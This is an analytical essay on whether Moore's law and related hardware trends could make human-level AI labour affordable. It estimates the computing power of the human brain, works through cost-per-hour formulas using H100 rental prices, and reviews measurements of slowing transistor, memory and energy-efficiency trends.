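# Whether hardware trends such as Moore's law will make human-level AI labour feasible

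## The question and the arithmetic behind it

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. For decades, forecasters have used it and related trends in the speed and price of chips to argue that machines will eventually do the work that employers now pay people to do. Their argument assumes that computing gets cheaper at a steady rate, and that a competent person's work takes a finite amount of computing, since a human brain does it with finite matter and energy. If both premises hold, the computing needed for an hour of human work will eventually cost less than the hour's wage.

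The argument appeals partly because it yields dates, and because those dates move little even when the inputs change a lot. Suppose the computing needed to do a job costs a thousand times a human worker's wage today, and its price halves every two years. Ten halvings cut the price by a factor of about a thousand, so the computing matches the wage in twenty years. A forecaster who thinks the job needs a thousand times more computing would get forty years, so a thousandfold error in the requirement shifts the date by only two decades. As long as the price keeps halving, any finite amount of computing eventually becomes affordable.

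Even if both premises hold, human-level AI labour may not be feasible. The finite computing requirement is for a program that can do the work, and cheaper computing does not supply that program. There also may not be enough chips to run millions of machines, even if running one costs less than a human worker's wage.

### What Moore's law covers

The basic unit of computation is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. Speed is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. The original statement of Moore's law was about the cost of manufacturing and used neither unit.

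Gordon Moore ran the research laboratories of the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor when he made the prediction that became Moore's law. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) explained that putting more components on one piece of silicon lowers the cost of each, because the same silicon and package hold more of them. Past a certain point, so many circuits are defective that the cost per component rises again. In any given year there is therefore a number of components per circuit at which each one is cheapest. Moore put that number at 50 in 1965 and said it was doubling every year. He expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, with each component at a tenth of the 1965 cost, and 65,000 by 1975. He had little evidence for this forecast, having drawn a line through five points covering 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

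Ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, attributed the roughly 65,000-fold growth since 1959 to three sources in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975). Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for a factor of about 32, or 640 together. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what he called circuit and device cleverness, mostly ways of wasting less of the chip's surface on isolation and wiring. Designers had nearly used that up, and he doubted that it could give more than another factor of four. He therefore expected the pace to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. Semiconductor Engineering's *Moore's Law* gives another reason for the revision, a shift of attention from dense memory circuits to processors, but the 1975 paper bases it on the limits of packing.

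This breakdown shows why it can be misleading to call the trend a "law", as the Caltech professor Carver Mead did in the early 1970s. Several separate kinds of progress produced the smooth curve, and one of them was already running out in 1975. Whether other kinds can replace one that runs out is an empirical question each time.

Doubling the number of transistors also does not by itself make a chip faster. Moore addresses this once in his 1965 paper, in a passage on heat, where he writes that smaller dimensions make it possible to run a circuit faster for the same power per unit area. This claim depends on the physics of shrinking and could stop being true while transistor counts kept rising. Extra transistors can also do more operations in parallel, but only if designers arrange them that way and programmers find work that can be divided.

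Moore's law does not imply low prices either. Intel's *Press Kit* now describes the law as a doubling "with minimal rise in cost", but the maker's cost is not the price the buyer pays. Nvidia, the leading seller of AI chips, had a gross margin of 74.8 percent in the quarter ending October 25, 2026, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026), so production costs were about a quarter of what its customers paid. A transistor count also gives no information about what any program running on the chip can do.

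Price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar buys after adjusting for inflation, is the better measure for the argument about labour. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2026) charts it in FLOP/s per dollar for graphics processors (GPUs), the type of chip on which most AI runs. The chart uses theoretical peak speed at 32-bit precision, although AI developers typically use less precise numbers that the chips handle faster. It also counts only the purchase price, leaving out electricity, cooling and buildings. Both limits recur throughout the literature. *Trends in AI* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, has a related series in which price-performance for AI chips has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023.

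No real workload reaches a chip's peak speed, because the chip sits idle while data arrive from memory or other chips. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a workload achieves.

AI labour requires computing power both to train a model and to run it. Training compute is all the operations a developer uses to produce the model. Running compute, which engineers call inference, is what the finished model uses each time it does some work. The developer pays for training once, however many copies of the model are put to work, but running compute costs money for every hour of work. Training compute therefore mainly affects whether a capable system exists at all, while running compute mainly affects whether it costs less than a human worker's wage.

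### What would count as human-level labour

Human-level AI labour means AI doing work that employers now pay for, to the standard of a competent person. The natural measure is the human-equivalent hour, the amount of work a competent person does in an hour, however long the AI takes to do it. A stricter standard is the drop-in worker, an AI system that can take over a person's job without anyone redesigning the job around it.

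A drop-in worker is much harder to achieve than automation of scattered tasks because jobs are bundles of tasks. Figures from an Epoch AI essay on remote work show how large the gap may be. The essay defines remote work as work that a person can do entirely from home with a computer, digital tools and an internet connection. It used the language model GPT-4o to label every task in O*NET, a US government-sponsored database of occupations, and classed about 34 percent of the tasks as remote. But only about 13 percent of occupations had all five of their most important tasks in that group, rising to 18 percent for the top three. A system confined to a computer could thus do a third of the listed tasks and still be able to fully take over far fewer than a third of the occupations. Only a small sample of the model's labels was checked by hand. An earlier study by Dingel and Neiman, which used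 survey answers about working conditions, found that people could do 37 percent of US jobs, accounting for about 46 percent of wages, entirely from home. Dingel and Neiman were instead estimating which jobs could move home in a pandemic, when employers and customers accept substitutes they would normally reject.

Many jobs, such as nursing, plumbing and cooking, require physical work that no amount of computing can do without a robot body, and general-purpose robotics has lagged well behind progress on text and images. Most estimates of the cost of AI labour therefore concern work done on a computer, and a forecast of "all human work" also needs a separate forecast for robots.

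Definitions also differ on price. In 2023 the foundation Open Philanthropy ran an essay contest that defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do "nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less". *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) took this definition literally. It distinguished AGI from two lesser achievements that would not meet the definition, a superhuman system that is expensive to run and a cheap one whose abilities are uneven. It also noted that almost any cost may be worth paying for an exceptional feat that someone needs to perform only once. But the economic value of labour comes from ordinary tasks repeated in bulk, so a system that did a bookkeeper's work for $5,000 an hour would not replace bookkeepers.

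Human-level AI labour has to meet three requirements, and evidence that it meets one is often presented as if it settled the others. *Ability* means that a system can do the work. *Cost* means that running the system for a human-equivalent hour costs less than the human wage. *Quantity* means that there are enough chips to run as many copies as the work requires. In their forecast, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave separate probabilities for inventing the algorithms, bringing the running cost below $25 an hour, and scaling up the production of chips and power.

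### Two formulas

Cost and quantity reduce to short formulas. Let *F* be the computing speed, in FLOP/s, that an AI system needs in order to work at the pace of one person. Let *p* be the peak speed of a chip, *u* its utilisation and *r* the price of using it for an hour. One chip then delivers *u × p* useful operations per second, and one worker occupies *F / (u × p)* chips. Multiplying by the hourly price gives the cost:

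**Cost per human-equivalent hour = F × r / (u × p)**

Dividing the total useful speed of all available chips by the needs of one worker gives the quantity:

**Number of workers = chips × u × p / F**

Suppose *F* and *p* are both 10^15 FLOP/s. This value of *p* is close to the peak of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip, in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI. If utilisation is 30 percent and each chip costs $2 an hour, a worker needs 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3, chips and costs about $6.70 an hour. The US federal minimum wage is higher, at $7.25.

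The $2 is a round number, and rental rates have changed. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026), citing the trading platform Ornn, reports an H100 rate of $3.28 an hour on September 7, 2026, up 22 percent in a month. At that rate the same worker costs about $10.90. Prices also vary with how they are measured and with the terms of the contract. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives $2.74 for completed rentals in mid-October and a median of $3.53 for advertised ones. SemiAnalysis' broad index, described in *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, averaged $6.62 in the second half of 2023 and $2.80 in March 2026. For one-year contracts, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* gives a low of $1.70 in October 2025 and $2.35 by the following March.

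| H100 rental price | *r*, per hour | Cost per human-equivalent hour if *F* = 10^15 |
|---|---|---|
| Broad index, second half of 2023 (SemiAnalysis) | $6.62 | $22.10 |
| One-year contract, October 2025 (SemiAnalysis) | $1.70 | $5.70 |
| One-year contract, March 2026 (SemiAnalysis) | $2.35 | $7.80 |
| Ornn rate, September 2026 (정) | $3.28 | $10.90 |
| Completed rentals, October 2026 (EconoTimes) | $2.74 | $9.10 |
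| Advertised rentals, October 2026 (EconoTimes) | $3.53 | $11.80 |

The rise in rental prices during 2026 counts against the simple version of the argument, in which an ageing chip can only get cheaper. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said in November that customers renewing multiyear rentals of the H100's generation had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate, as Observer reported. Kress has an interest in reporting strong demand because Nvidia sells the chips, but independent price series have also risen from their 2025 lows. In the September figures from 정, Nvidia's later B200 rented for $6.75, about twice the H100's rate, so it lowers the cost of an AI worker only if it does more than twice the useful work. Kress also said that the price of tokens, the word fragments by which AI services meter their output, had fallen by nearly 60 percent since May. Output can get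 cheaper while chips get more expensive if each chip-hour yields more output, or if sellers accept thinner margins.

Quantity and cost are also more closely linked than the two formulas suggest. With the values of the worked example, a million chips run 300,000 AI workers at once. Because they need no sleep, they work as many hours in a week as about 1.3 million people on a 40-hour schedule. Epoch AI's remote-work essay considers a hundredfold to thousandfold increase in the number of remote workers, with tens of billions of them running in data centres. Ten billion would take about 33 billion chips of the H100's speed. As long as chips are scarce, employers will bid for them. If an AI worker replaces a person who costs $30 an hour, an employer in the worked example still breaks even at a rent of $9 per chip-hour, so bidding could push the AI worker's cost above the calculated $6.70 an hour.

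All these changes in rent amount to a factor of about four, but the uncertainty in *F* is much larger. If the work takes 10^13 FLOP/s, the example gives 7 cents an hour, and if it takes 10^18, it gives about $6,700. Better software can lower *F* with no change in the chips, so forecasters use the term effective compute, meaning physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. An engineer can measure *F* for a program that already does a job but can only guess it for one that nobody has written, and neither formula can be used to predict whether anyone will write it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who took the human brain as their best anchor, gave 80 percent odds that the true requirement lies within four orders of magnitude of their brain estimate in either direction, a range whose top is a hundred million times its bottom.

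## Estimates from the computing power of the human brain

The human brain can do the full range of human work, so forecasters have used it to estimate *F*, the computing speed that an AI worker needs. Prominent estimates run from 10^14 to 10^21 operations a second. At the earlier example's $2 chip-hour and 30 percent utilisation, an hour of AI labour would cost 67 cents at the low end and $6.7 million at the high end. The estimates differ mostly because forecasters disagree about how often brain cells do something that a computer would have to reproduce, and how much arithmetic that would take.

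### Scaling up from the retina

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Moravec (1998) estimated that matching the brain would take 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second), or 10^14 instructions a second. He scaled up from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, whose job is well understood and similar to what robot vision programs do. A million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each one signals edges or movement in its own patch of the image. Moravec estimated that the retina processes about ten images a second, each of a million points. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so a million detections ten times a second would take 1,000 MIPS. He multiplied this by 100,000 because the brain is about that many times as large as the retina.

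The choice of multiplier matters a great deal. Moravec put the retina at 100 million neurons (nerve cells) and the brain at 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000. Scaling by neurons instead of by size would have given 10^12. He also had to assume that the rest of the brain computes about as densely as the retina.

Moravec checked his estimate against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its custom chips examined 200 million positions a second, which would take an ordinary computer about 3 million MIPS, or a thirtieth of his estimate for the whole brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he had no measurement of that share, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible, so the check rules out very little.

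Moravec also assumed very good software. His figure of 10^14 instructions a second allows 1,000 a second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons, which he conceded is probably too few to simulate a neuron. He had in mind efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

Moravec then asked when a machine of that speed, 100 million MIPS, would cost about $1,000. He saw no reason to use a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when millions of people could be hired cheaply. In 1990, $1,000 bought about 1 MIPS. At the 1980s pace of one doubling every 18 months, the 26 to 27 doublings needed would take about forty years. Moravec thought the doubling time had since shrunk to 12 months, and he predicted that cheap machines would reach the required speed in the 2020s.

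### Counting signals between neurons

Most other estimates count the signals that neurons exchange. A neuron sends brief electrical pulses, called spikes, to other neurons through junctions called synapses. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second per synapse and 5 bits per signal. This comes to 2.5 × 10^17, and he gave the result as 10^17 operations a second. He treated this as roughly an upper bound and Moravec's 10^14 as a lower one, because the brain may use many neurons to do one neuron's work.

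The inventor Ray Kurzweil used a similar method. In 1999 he multiplied 100 trillion connections by 200 calculations a second for each, to get 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, as reported in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020). In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil settled on 10^16.

Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy and compared four ways of making the estimate. One of them, the mechanistic method, models the brain's signalling in enough detail to reproduce what the brain does. It resembles Bostrom's calculation, but Carlsmith used much lower firing rates. Recordings suggest that neurons usually fire between 0.01 and 10 times a second, and the neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would use more energy than the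 whole brain normally consumes. Carlsmith therefore assumed 0.1 to 1 spike a second. Using 1 spike a second instead of 100 in Bostrom's calculation lowers the result to 2.5 × 10^15.

If the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, Carlsmith's firing rates imply that 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arrive at synapses each second. The simplest model uses one FLOP per spike to add the strength of the synapse to the voltage of the receiving neuron. Carlsmith's higher allowance was 100 FLOP per spike, which covers a published estimate of 40 FLOP for the way a synapse's response rises and fades and leaves some room for processes the simple model omits. The resulting estimate for the brain is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

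A computer must also work out when each neuron fires, and it may have to do so many times a second even if the neuron stays silent. Carlsmith estimated this computation separately. For all 10^11 neurons, he got about 10^13 FLOP/s using the very simple units of artificial neural networks, 10^15 using a compact model that reproduces many known firing patterns, and 10^17 using the classic Hodgkin-Huxley equations for the currents through a cell's membrane. He judged the Hodgkin-Huxley equations to be more detailed than the brain's tasks require.

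Carlsmith gave the other three methods less weight in his conclusion. The functional method takes the computing power that programs need to imitate one brain region and scales it up to the whole brain, as Moravec did with the retina. Carlsmith doubted that programs fully replicate such regions and that the retina resembles the rest of the brain. The limit method divides the brain's power consumption by the minimum energy physically needed to erase one bit of information. Anders Sandberg made such a calculation in 2016 and found a ceiling of about 2 × 10^22 irreversible operations a second. The communication method, which Carlsmith discussed only briefly, infers computing capacity from the amount of communication between neurons.

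Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain at its tasks, given the right software, and he put the chance of needing more than 10^21 FLOP/s below 10 percent. These are estimates of what would suffice, and the minimum could be lower. He compared the exercise to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which doesn't show how few bricks would be enough to cross the river. He also warned that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question, and that the experts he consulted may have favoured low figures.

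### Measuring communication instead of arithmetic

*Brain performance in TEPS* (2015), from the forecasting project AI Impacts, compares brains and computers by how fast they move information around, which avoids the question of how much arithmetic a spike is equivalent to. TEPS stands for traversed edges per second, a measure from a supercomputer benchmark in which a machine searches a huge random network, following every link between its nodes. In the brain, neurons are the nodes and synapses are the links, so a spike crossing a synapse counts as one traversed edge. With 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses and an average of 0.1 to 2 spikes a second, the brain performs 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS.

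Communication is worth measuring because moving data in large computers often takes more resources than calculating with them. The brain also appears to use at least a tenth of its energy to send signals over distance, which evolution would be unlikely to preserve if communication were unimportant. Researchers can also count spikes without knowing what the brain is computing. But the comparison assumes that following a link in the benchmark is equivalent to passing on a spike. It also does not account for differences in structure, since a node in the benchmark has 32 links on average and a neuron has several thousand.

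In 2015 the fastest machine on the benchmark reached 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS, just above the low end of the estimated range for the brain. Renting the equivalent of a brain would have cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. AI Impacts guessed that the price would fall below $100 an hour in seven to fourteen years.

AI Impacts converted the result to FLOP/s using the ratio between the two measures in a small number of existing computers. This gives the 1 to 34 × 10^16 FLOP/s in its *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017), which is ten to several hundred times Carlsmith's central figure. The two estimates start from almost the same number of spikes, so the difference comes from the conversion. Supercomputers perform hundreds of arithmetic operations for every link they follow, and the conversion assumes the brain does the same. If the brain does little arithmetic per signal, the converted figure is too high.

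### Why one estimate is 100,000 times higher

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the brain's computing power at 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s. They started with 10^15 to 10^16, from Carlsmith and a related report by Ajeya Cotra, and made two corrections. They added about three orders of magnitude because a real neuron is far more complex than an artificial one, and about two more because a neuron computes even when it does not fire. A neuron can fire about 100 times a second but fires only about once. They argued that counting only the spikes is like estimating the size of a computer file by counting its 1s and ignoring its 0s.

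Correcting for silent neurons is not enough to raise the estimate to 10^20. Carlsmith's separate estimate for firing decisions already assumes that every neuron is recomputed 100 to 10,000 times a second, and it is still at most 10^17 with the three neuron models described above, because the brain has thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses. Updating every synapse each millisecond as well would take 10^17 to 10^18 updates a second, so the frequency of computation can explain part of the gap, and the rest depends on how complicated a neuron is.

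The main evidence that neurons are very complicated comes from David Beniaguev and colleagues, who trained an artificial neural network to predict the output of a cortical neuron. They needed seven layers with 128 channels each. Carlsmith calculated that running this network takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, or 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons. When the researchers removed the effects of one type of receptor, a network with a single hidden layer was enough, so most of the computing went into reproducing what that receptor does.

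Carlsmith gave this result limited weight for several reasons. The network imitated a detailed computer model of a neuron, which may itself be wrong. It had to predict both the voltage and the timing of individual spikes very precisely, and the brain may not depend on such precision. Beniaguev and colleagues also expected that a smaller network could do the same job. And a system can be hard to predict without being able to do anything as complex as the program that predicts it, just as a hurricane cannot do the work of the supercomputer that may be needed to forecast it. The researchers proposed a direct test, teaching a single living neuron to recognise handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the high figure.

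Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also argued that a synapse would not need its hundreds of proteins if it only stored one number. But Carlsmith noted that a living cell may need a lot of machinery just to keep one number stable while its molecules break down and get replaced. The protein count therefore does not show how much computing a substitute for the synapse would need.

| Estimate | What it counts | *F*, operations per second | Cost per hour in the worked example |
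|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Retina, scaled by size | 10^14 | $0.67 |
| Carlsmith, central figure | Spikes and firing decisions | 10^15 | $6.70 |
| Kurzweil | Connections and calculations per second | 10^16 | $67 |
| Bostrom, upper bound | Signals at 100 a second | 10^17 | $670 |
| AI Impacts | Communication, converted to FLOP/s | 10^16 to 3.4 × 10^17 | $67 to $2,300 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | Complex neurons that compute constantly | 10^20 to 10^21 | $670,000 to $6.7 million |

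The evidence favours the lower estimates in the table, though not decisively. The energy limit on firing rates is based on measurements, and applying it removes most of the difference between Bostrom's and Carlsmith's estimates. Estimates of 10^20 and above depend heavily on one model of one type of neuron. Still, nobody has shown that a simple model of a neuron can reproduce what a brain does, so the high estimates remain possible.

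### Did the hardware arrive on time?

Moravec's date can now be checked. An H100 sells for roughly $26,000 to $30,000 and has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s, so $1,000 buys 3.3 to 3.8 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's figure for a complete H100 server in 2023 works out to 4.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s for $1,000, although they assume each chip runs at about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Both figures fall short of 10^14 by a factor of two or three. If price-performance has since grown by the 49 percent a year that Epoch AI reports, $1,000 began to buy more than 10^14 FLOP/s in 2025 or 2026.

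Because an instruction is not quite the same as a FLOP, Grace (2015), in *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, used an empirical relation between the two to convert Moravec's 100 million MIPS into about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. By that measure, $1,000 worth of an H100 was already enough in 2023. Adjusting for inflation strengthens this result, because US prices have roughly doubled since 1998. Moravec's forecast of processing speed was therefore about right, and more accurate than his 2009 revision, in which he wrote that reductions in cost had slowed and that closing the gap would take another 20 or 30 years.

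But Moravec's prediction was for $1,000 home computers, and an H100 costs 30 times as much. The chip also reaches its top speed only on the matrix arithmetic Nvidia designed it for. Moravec allowed for this kind of specialisation when he rated Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS for chess but only 1,000 MIPS for anything else.

Memory is a bigger problem. Moravec estimated that a machine would need 100 million megabytes to match the brain, one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so holding that much would take 1,250 of them and cost more than $30 million. Some estimates that Carlsmith collected put the memory needed at about one bit per synapse, which would still take more than 150 chips. Cheaper memory exists, but it delivers data to the processor more slowly. For about $1,000, a buyer can thus match Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed, but not get enough fast memory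 to match the brain's.

Bostrom's forecast was for supercomputers rather than cheap machines. He expected supercomputers to reach 10^17 operations a second between 2015 and 2024. According to Carlsmith, the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, could do about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s by 2020.

In 2017, AI Impacts defined human-level hardware as hardware that matches the brain for about $100 an hour, which required between 0.4 and 13 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar. It gave a 30 percent chance that hardware had already reached this level, 45 percent that it would do so by 2040 and 25 percent that it would take longer. The 2023 H100 server is within the required range, so it is still unclear whether hardware has reached human level by this definition.

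None of these results shows that AI gains an ability as soon as the necessary hardware exists. Grace made this point in 2015, when computing power equal to Moravec's estimate already rented for about $3 an hour. If his figure was right and hardware mattered much more than software, she wrote, "we would already be in the robot revolution". She also thought his $1,000 threshold was too strict. A $1,000 machine working 40 hours a week for a few years costs about 16 cents an hour, far less than any wage it would replace, while a $1 million machine could already compete with a well-paid person. With the higher price limit, human-level AI should have come about a decade earlier than Moravec predicted.

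The absence of a robot revolution in 2015 means either that the brain needs more than 10^14 operations a second or that hardware is not enough. The idea that ability arrives when computers match the brain does not hold under the high estimates either. If the brain performs 10^20 FLOP/s, matching it would take more than 300,000 H100s at 30 percent utilisation. Language models already write essays and computer code on a tiny fraction of that, so at least some of the work people do needs much less computing than the brain performs.

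### Whether the program follows the hardware

The main objection to all these forecasts is that a computer as fast as the brain still needs a program that does what the brain does. Bostrom expected neuroscience to supply much of that program. He thought researchers might know enough by 2004 to 2008 to efficiently simulate the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. In 2020 Carlsmith reported that researchers still did not know what tasks most of the brain's circuits perform.

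The roundworm *C. elegans* shows that computing speed helps little without this knowledge. It has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but nobody has built a simulation that behaves like the real worm across a wide range of situations. Even at the 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron implied by Beniaguev's network, simulating all 302 neurons would take only about 6 × 10^12 FLOP/s, less than 1 percent of an H100's speed. Better access to the brain may not be enough either. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the 6502, a simple microprocessor, in which they could observe and change everything. They found patterns in the data, but these did not meaningfully explain how the chip processes information.

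Moravec replied that computing power sets the pace of AI research. Computers became about 100,000 times as powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers worked throughout on machines of about 1 MIPS, because their funding shrank and more groups had to share it. He blamed this for the field's slow progress. From 1990 the power available to an AI program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country. Programs that read printed letters relied on hand-built rules when computers had 10 MIPS, but could learn unusual typefaces from examples above 100 MIPS.

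Chess is Moravec's most useful case because chess researchers kept their access to large computers while the rest of the field did not. Over forty years, chess programs improved from very weak play to world-champion level. Moravec attributed this to a few good ideas and, above all, to a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could examine. But the prestige of chess also attracted talented programmers and chip designers, so the case cannot show how much of the progress came from computing power alone. Fast search also suits a game with fixed rules unusually well.

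Machine learning strengthens his reply. A developer who trains a model does not have to know how the brain works, or even how to write the program, because training produces the program from data and computing power. Moravec anticipated this when he imagined factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as those inside robots, that would learn from large sets of examples and then copy the results into every robot. Bostrom was less optimistic about backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks. He thought it worked well only up to a few thousand neurons, but developers now use it to train the largest language models.

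However, this version of the reply depends on training compute. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that used about 10^10 FLOP to label a picture but took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much. Moravec's date concerns only the compute needed to run an AI system, but some forecasters have used the same brain figures to estimate training compute.

### Why perception and movement are harder than reasoning

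Moravec also observed that perception and movement are harder for machines than reasoning, although they are easier for people. AI researchers call this Moravec's paradox. In his 1998 paper, he pictured human abilities as a landscape that advancing computer performance slowly floods. Arithmetic and rote memorisation are in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving are in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are on the peaks. By 1998 the water had reached the foothills, and he expected it to cover the peaks within another half century.

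His explanation was that people are good at what has long mattered for survival and bad at most other things. He estimated a person's capacity for general-purpose calculation at less than a millionth of a MIPS, or under one instruction a second, and that of one retina at 1,000 MIPS. A very slow computer can therefore beat a person at arithmetic, but a machine that sees as well as a person has to match some of the brain's most efficient work.

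Progress since then has only partly followed his order. General-purpose robots lag behind, as he expected, but language models hold fluent conversations, which he would have placed near the top. This is possibly because written language is compact and available to computers in enormous quantities, while comparable records of people moving and handling objects are scarce.

The paradox also means that no single value of *F* fits every job. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders observe that a call-centre worker has to keep her sight, sense of smell and athletic reflexes running while she talks on the phone. An AI system could do the job without any of these. It could also do arithmetic with a few thousand transistors, where a person uses billions of neurons. For office work, an estimate based on the whole brain may therefore be much too high. An AI system could leave out less in nursing or plumbing, where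 the worker has to see, move and handle objects all day.

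## What measurements of chip progress show

Moravec's forecast of processing speed was about right because computing kept getting cheaper for a quarter of a century after he made it. Whether it is still getting cheaper at that pace depends on which trend one means. People use "Moore's law" for at least five: the number of transistors on a chip, the number per unit of area, the cost of each transistor, the computing done per joule of energy, and price-performance. These improved roughly together for decades because a smaller transistor was also cheaper and used less energy. Their rates have since diverged, and the trends closest to Moore's original claim have slowed the most.

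### Transistors per chip

Jonathan Koomey, who studies the energy use of computers, concluded in October 2026 that Moore's law is "definitely slowing" (*What's next for computing?*, Koomey, 2026). He was presenting the first results from a new database of processors that he built with colleagues at MIT. His graph covers CPUs, the general-purpose processors at the centre of most computers. It compares the average number of transistors per chip in each year from 1975 to 2025 with a line that doubles every two years. The average is a geometric mean, which keeps a few enormous chips from dominating it. MIT released the database on November 17, when a journal article on it was still in review (*MIT processor database just released*, Koomey, 2026). Koomey does not give a figure for the current pace in the text of either post.

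*Moore's law, checked against 247 real chips* (The Stochastic Parrot, 2026) is a crude, automated analysis of Wikipedia's list of microprocessors from 1970 to 2026. Transistor counts doubled every 2.12 years over the whole period. The doubling time was 2.08 years in the earlier half of the data and 2.44 years in the later half, but a difference that large could easily be chance (p = 0.16). The later chips also vary far more. Year of release explains 88 percent of the variation in transistor counts in the earlier half and only 35 percent in the later half, probably because "microprocessor" now covers very different products. Because the data are so scattered, the failure to confirm a slowdown is only weak evidence that none occurred.

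Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, suggested in 2023 that the doubling time had stretched to about three years, according to TechRadar's *Where we stand after 60 years of Moore’s Law*. This was a remark rather than a measurement. Over ten years, a two-year doubling time multiplies the transistor count by 32, a 2.44-year doubling time by 17 and a three-year doubling time by 10.

### Density and cost per transistor

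A manufacturer can put more transistors on a chip by making the chip larger, as Moore noted in 1975. Density, the number of transistors per square millimetre, excludes gains from larger chips. Density no longer grows at a single rate, because some parts of a chip still shrink much faster than others.

SRAM, the fast memory built into the processor itself, has been the slowest part to shrink. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processors for language models, cites figures for how SRAM density changed between generations of manufacturing, which the industry labels in nanometres (nm). If the labels were literal measurements, ideal shrinking from 65 nm to 7 nm would have multiplied density by 86. The real gain was about a fifth of that, or roughly 17 times. The next step, to 5 nm, added only about 13 percent, where ideal shrinking would have nearly doubled density. *Towards Memory Specialization* (2025)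 also finds that SRAM cells have barely shrunk since 7 nm. *The Future of Memory* (2025) explains that the transistors in these cells have to match each other closely, which manufacturers struggle to achieve as dimensions approach the size of atoms. Transistors that do calculations tolerate mismatch better, so they have kept shrinking.

New generations of chips also arrive less often, as computer architect John Hennessy noted in slides for a 2026 talk at Stanford University. He added that the industry's shared plan for developing chips ended about a decade ago, after 25 years, because it had become too hard.

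The evidence on cost per transistor is clearest for DRAM, a computer's main memory, which uses one transistor to store each bit. The cost per byte of DRAM has been flat for over a decade, according to *The Future of Memory*. If it had halved every two years, it would have fallen by a factor of 32 in a decade. Manufacturers can still shrink the memory cells, but smaller cells are so difficult to make that each one costs as much as before.

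The cost of a transistor in a processor is harder to establish. Manufacturers rarely publish their costs, and Nvidia's large gross margin makes the price of its chips a poor guide to what they cost to make. The SRAM figures imply that each SRAM transistor is more expensive at 5 nm than at 7 nm if a square millimetre of silicon costs over 13 percent more.

### Computing per joule

Koomey's law is the observation that the amount of computing a machine does per joule of energy has grown exponentially. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors*, estimate that it has increased roughly a quadrillionfold since ENIAC, an electronic computer from 1946, which works out to a doubling about every year and a half. *MIT Technology Review* reported in October 2026 that this trend has "begun to flag", according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026).

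AI chips don't show the same weakness. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) collected data on 102 data-centre chips that Nvidia released between 2007 and 2025. They divided each chip's peak speed by its rated power in watts, which gives operations per joule because a watt is one joule per second. For the fastest chip released each year, 16-bit operations per joule grew by 55 percent a year, doubling every 1.57 years.

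The newest manufacturing processes can supply only part of the 55 percent annual gain. The 2 nm process that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC began using in late 2025 cuts power by 25 to 30 percent at the same speed compared with its 3 nm process, according to Money.bg's *Половин век чиповете се подчиняваха на Закона на Мур за чиповете*. This means 33 to 43 percent more computing per joule. Even if such a gain came every two years, it would average only 15 to 20 percent a year, and chip designers would have to find the rest elsewhere.

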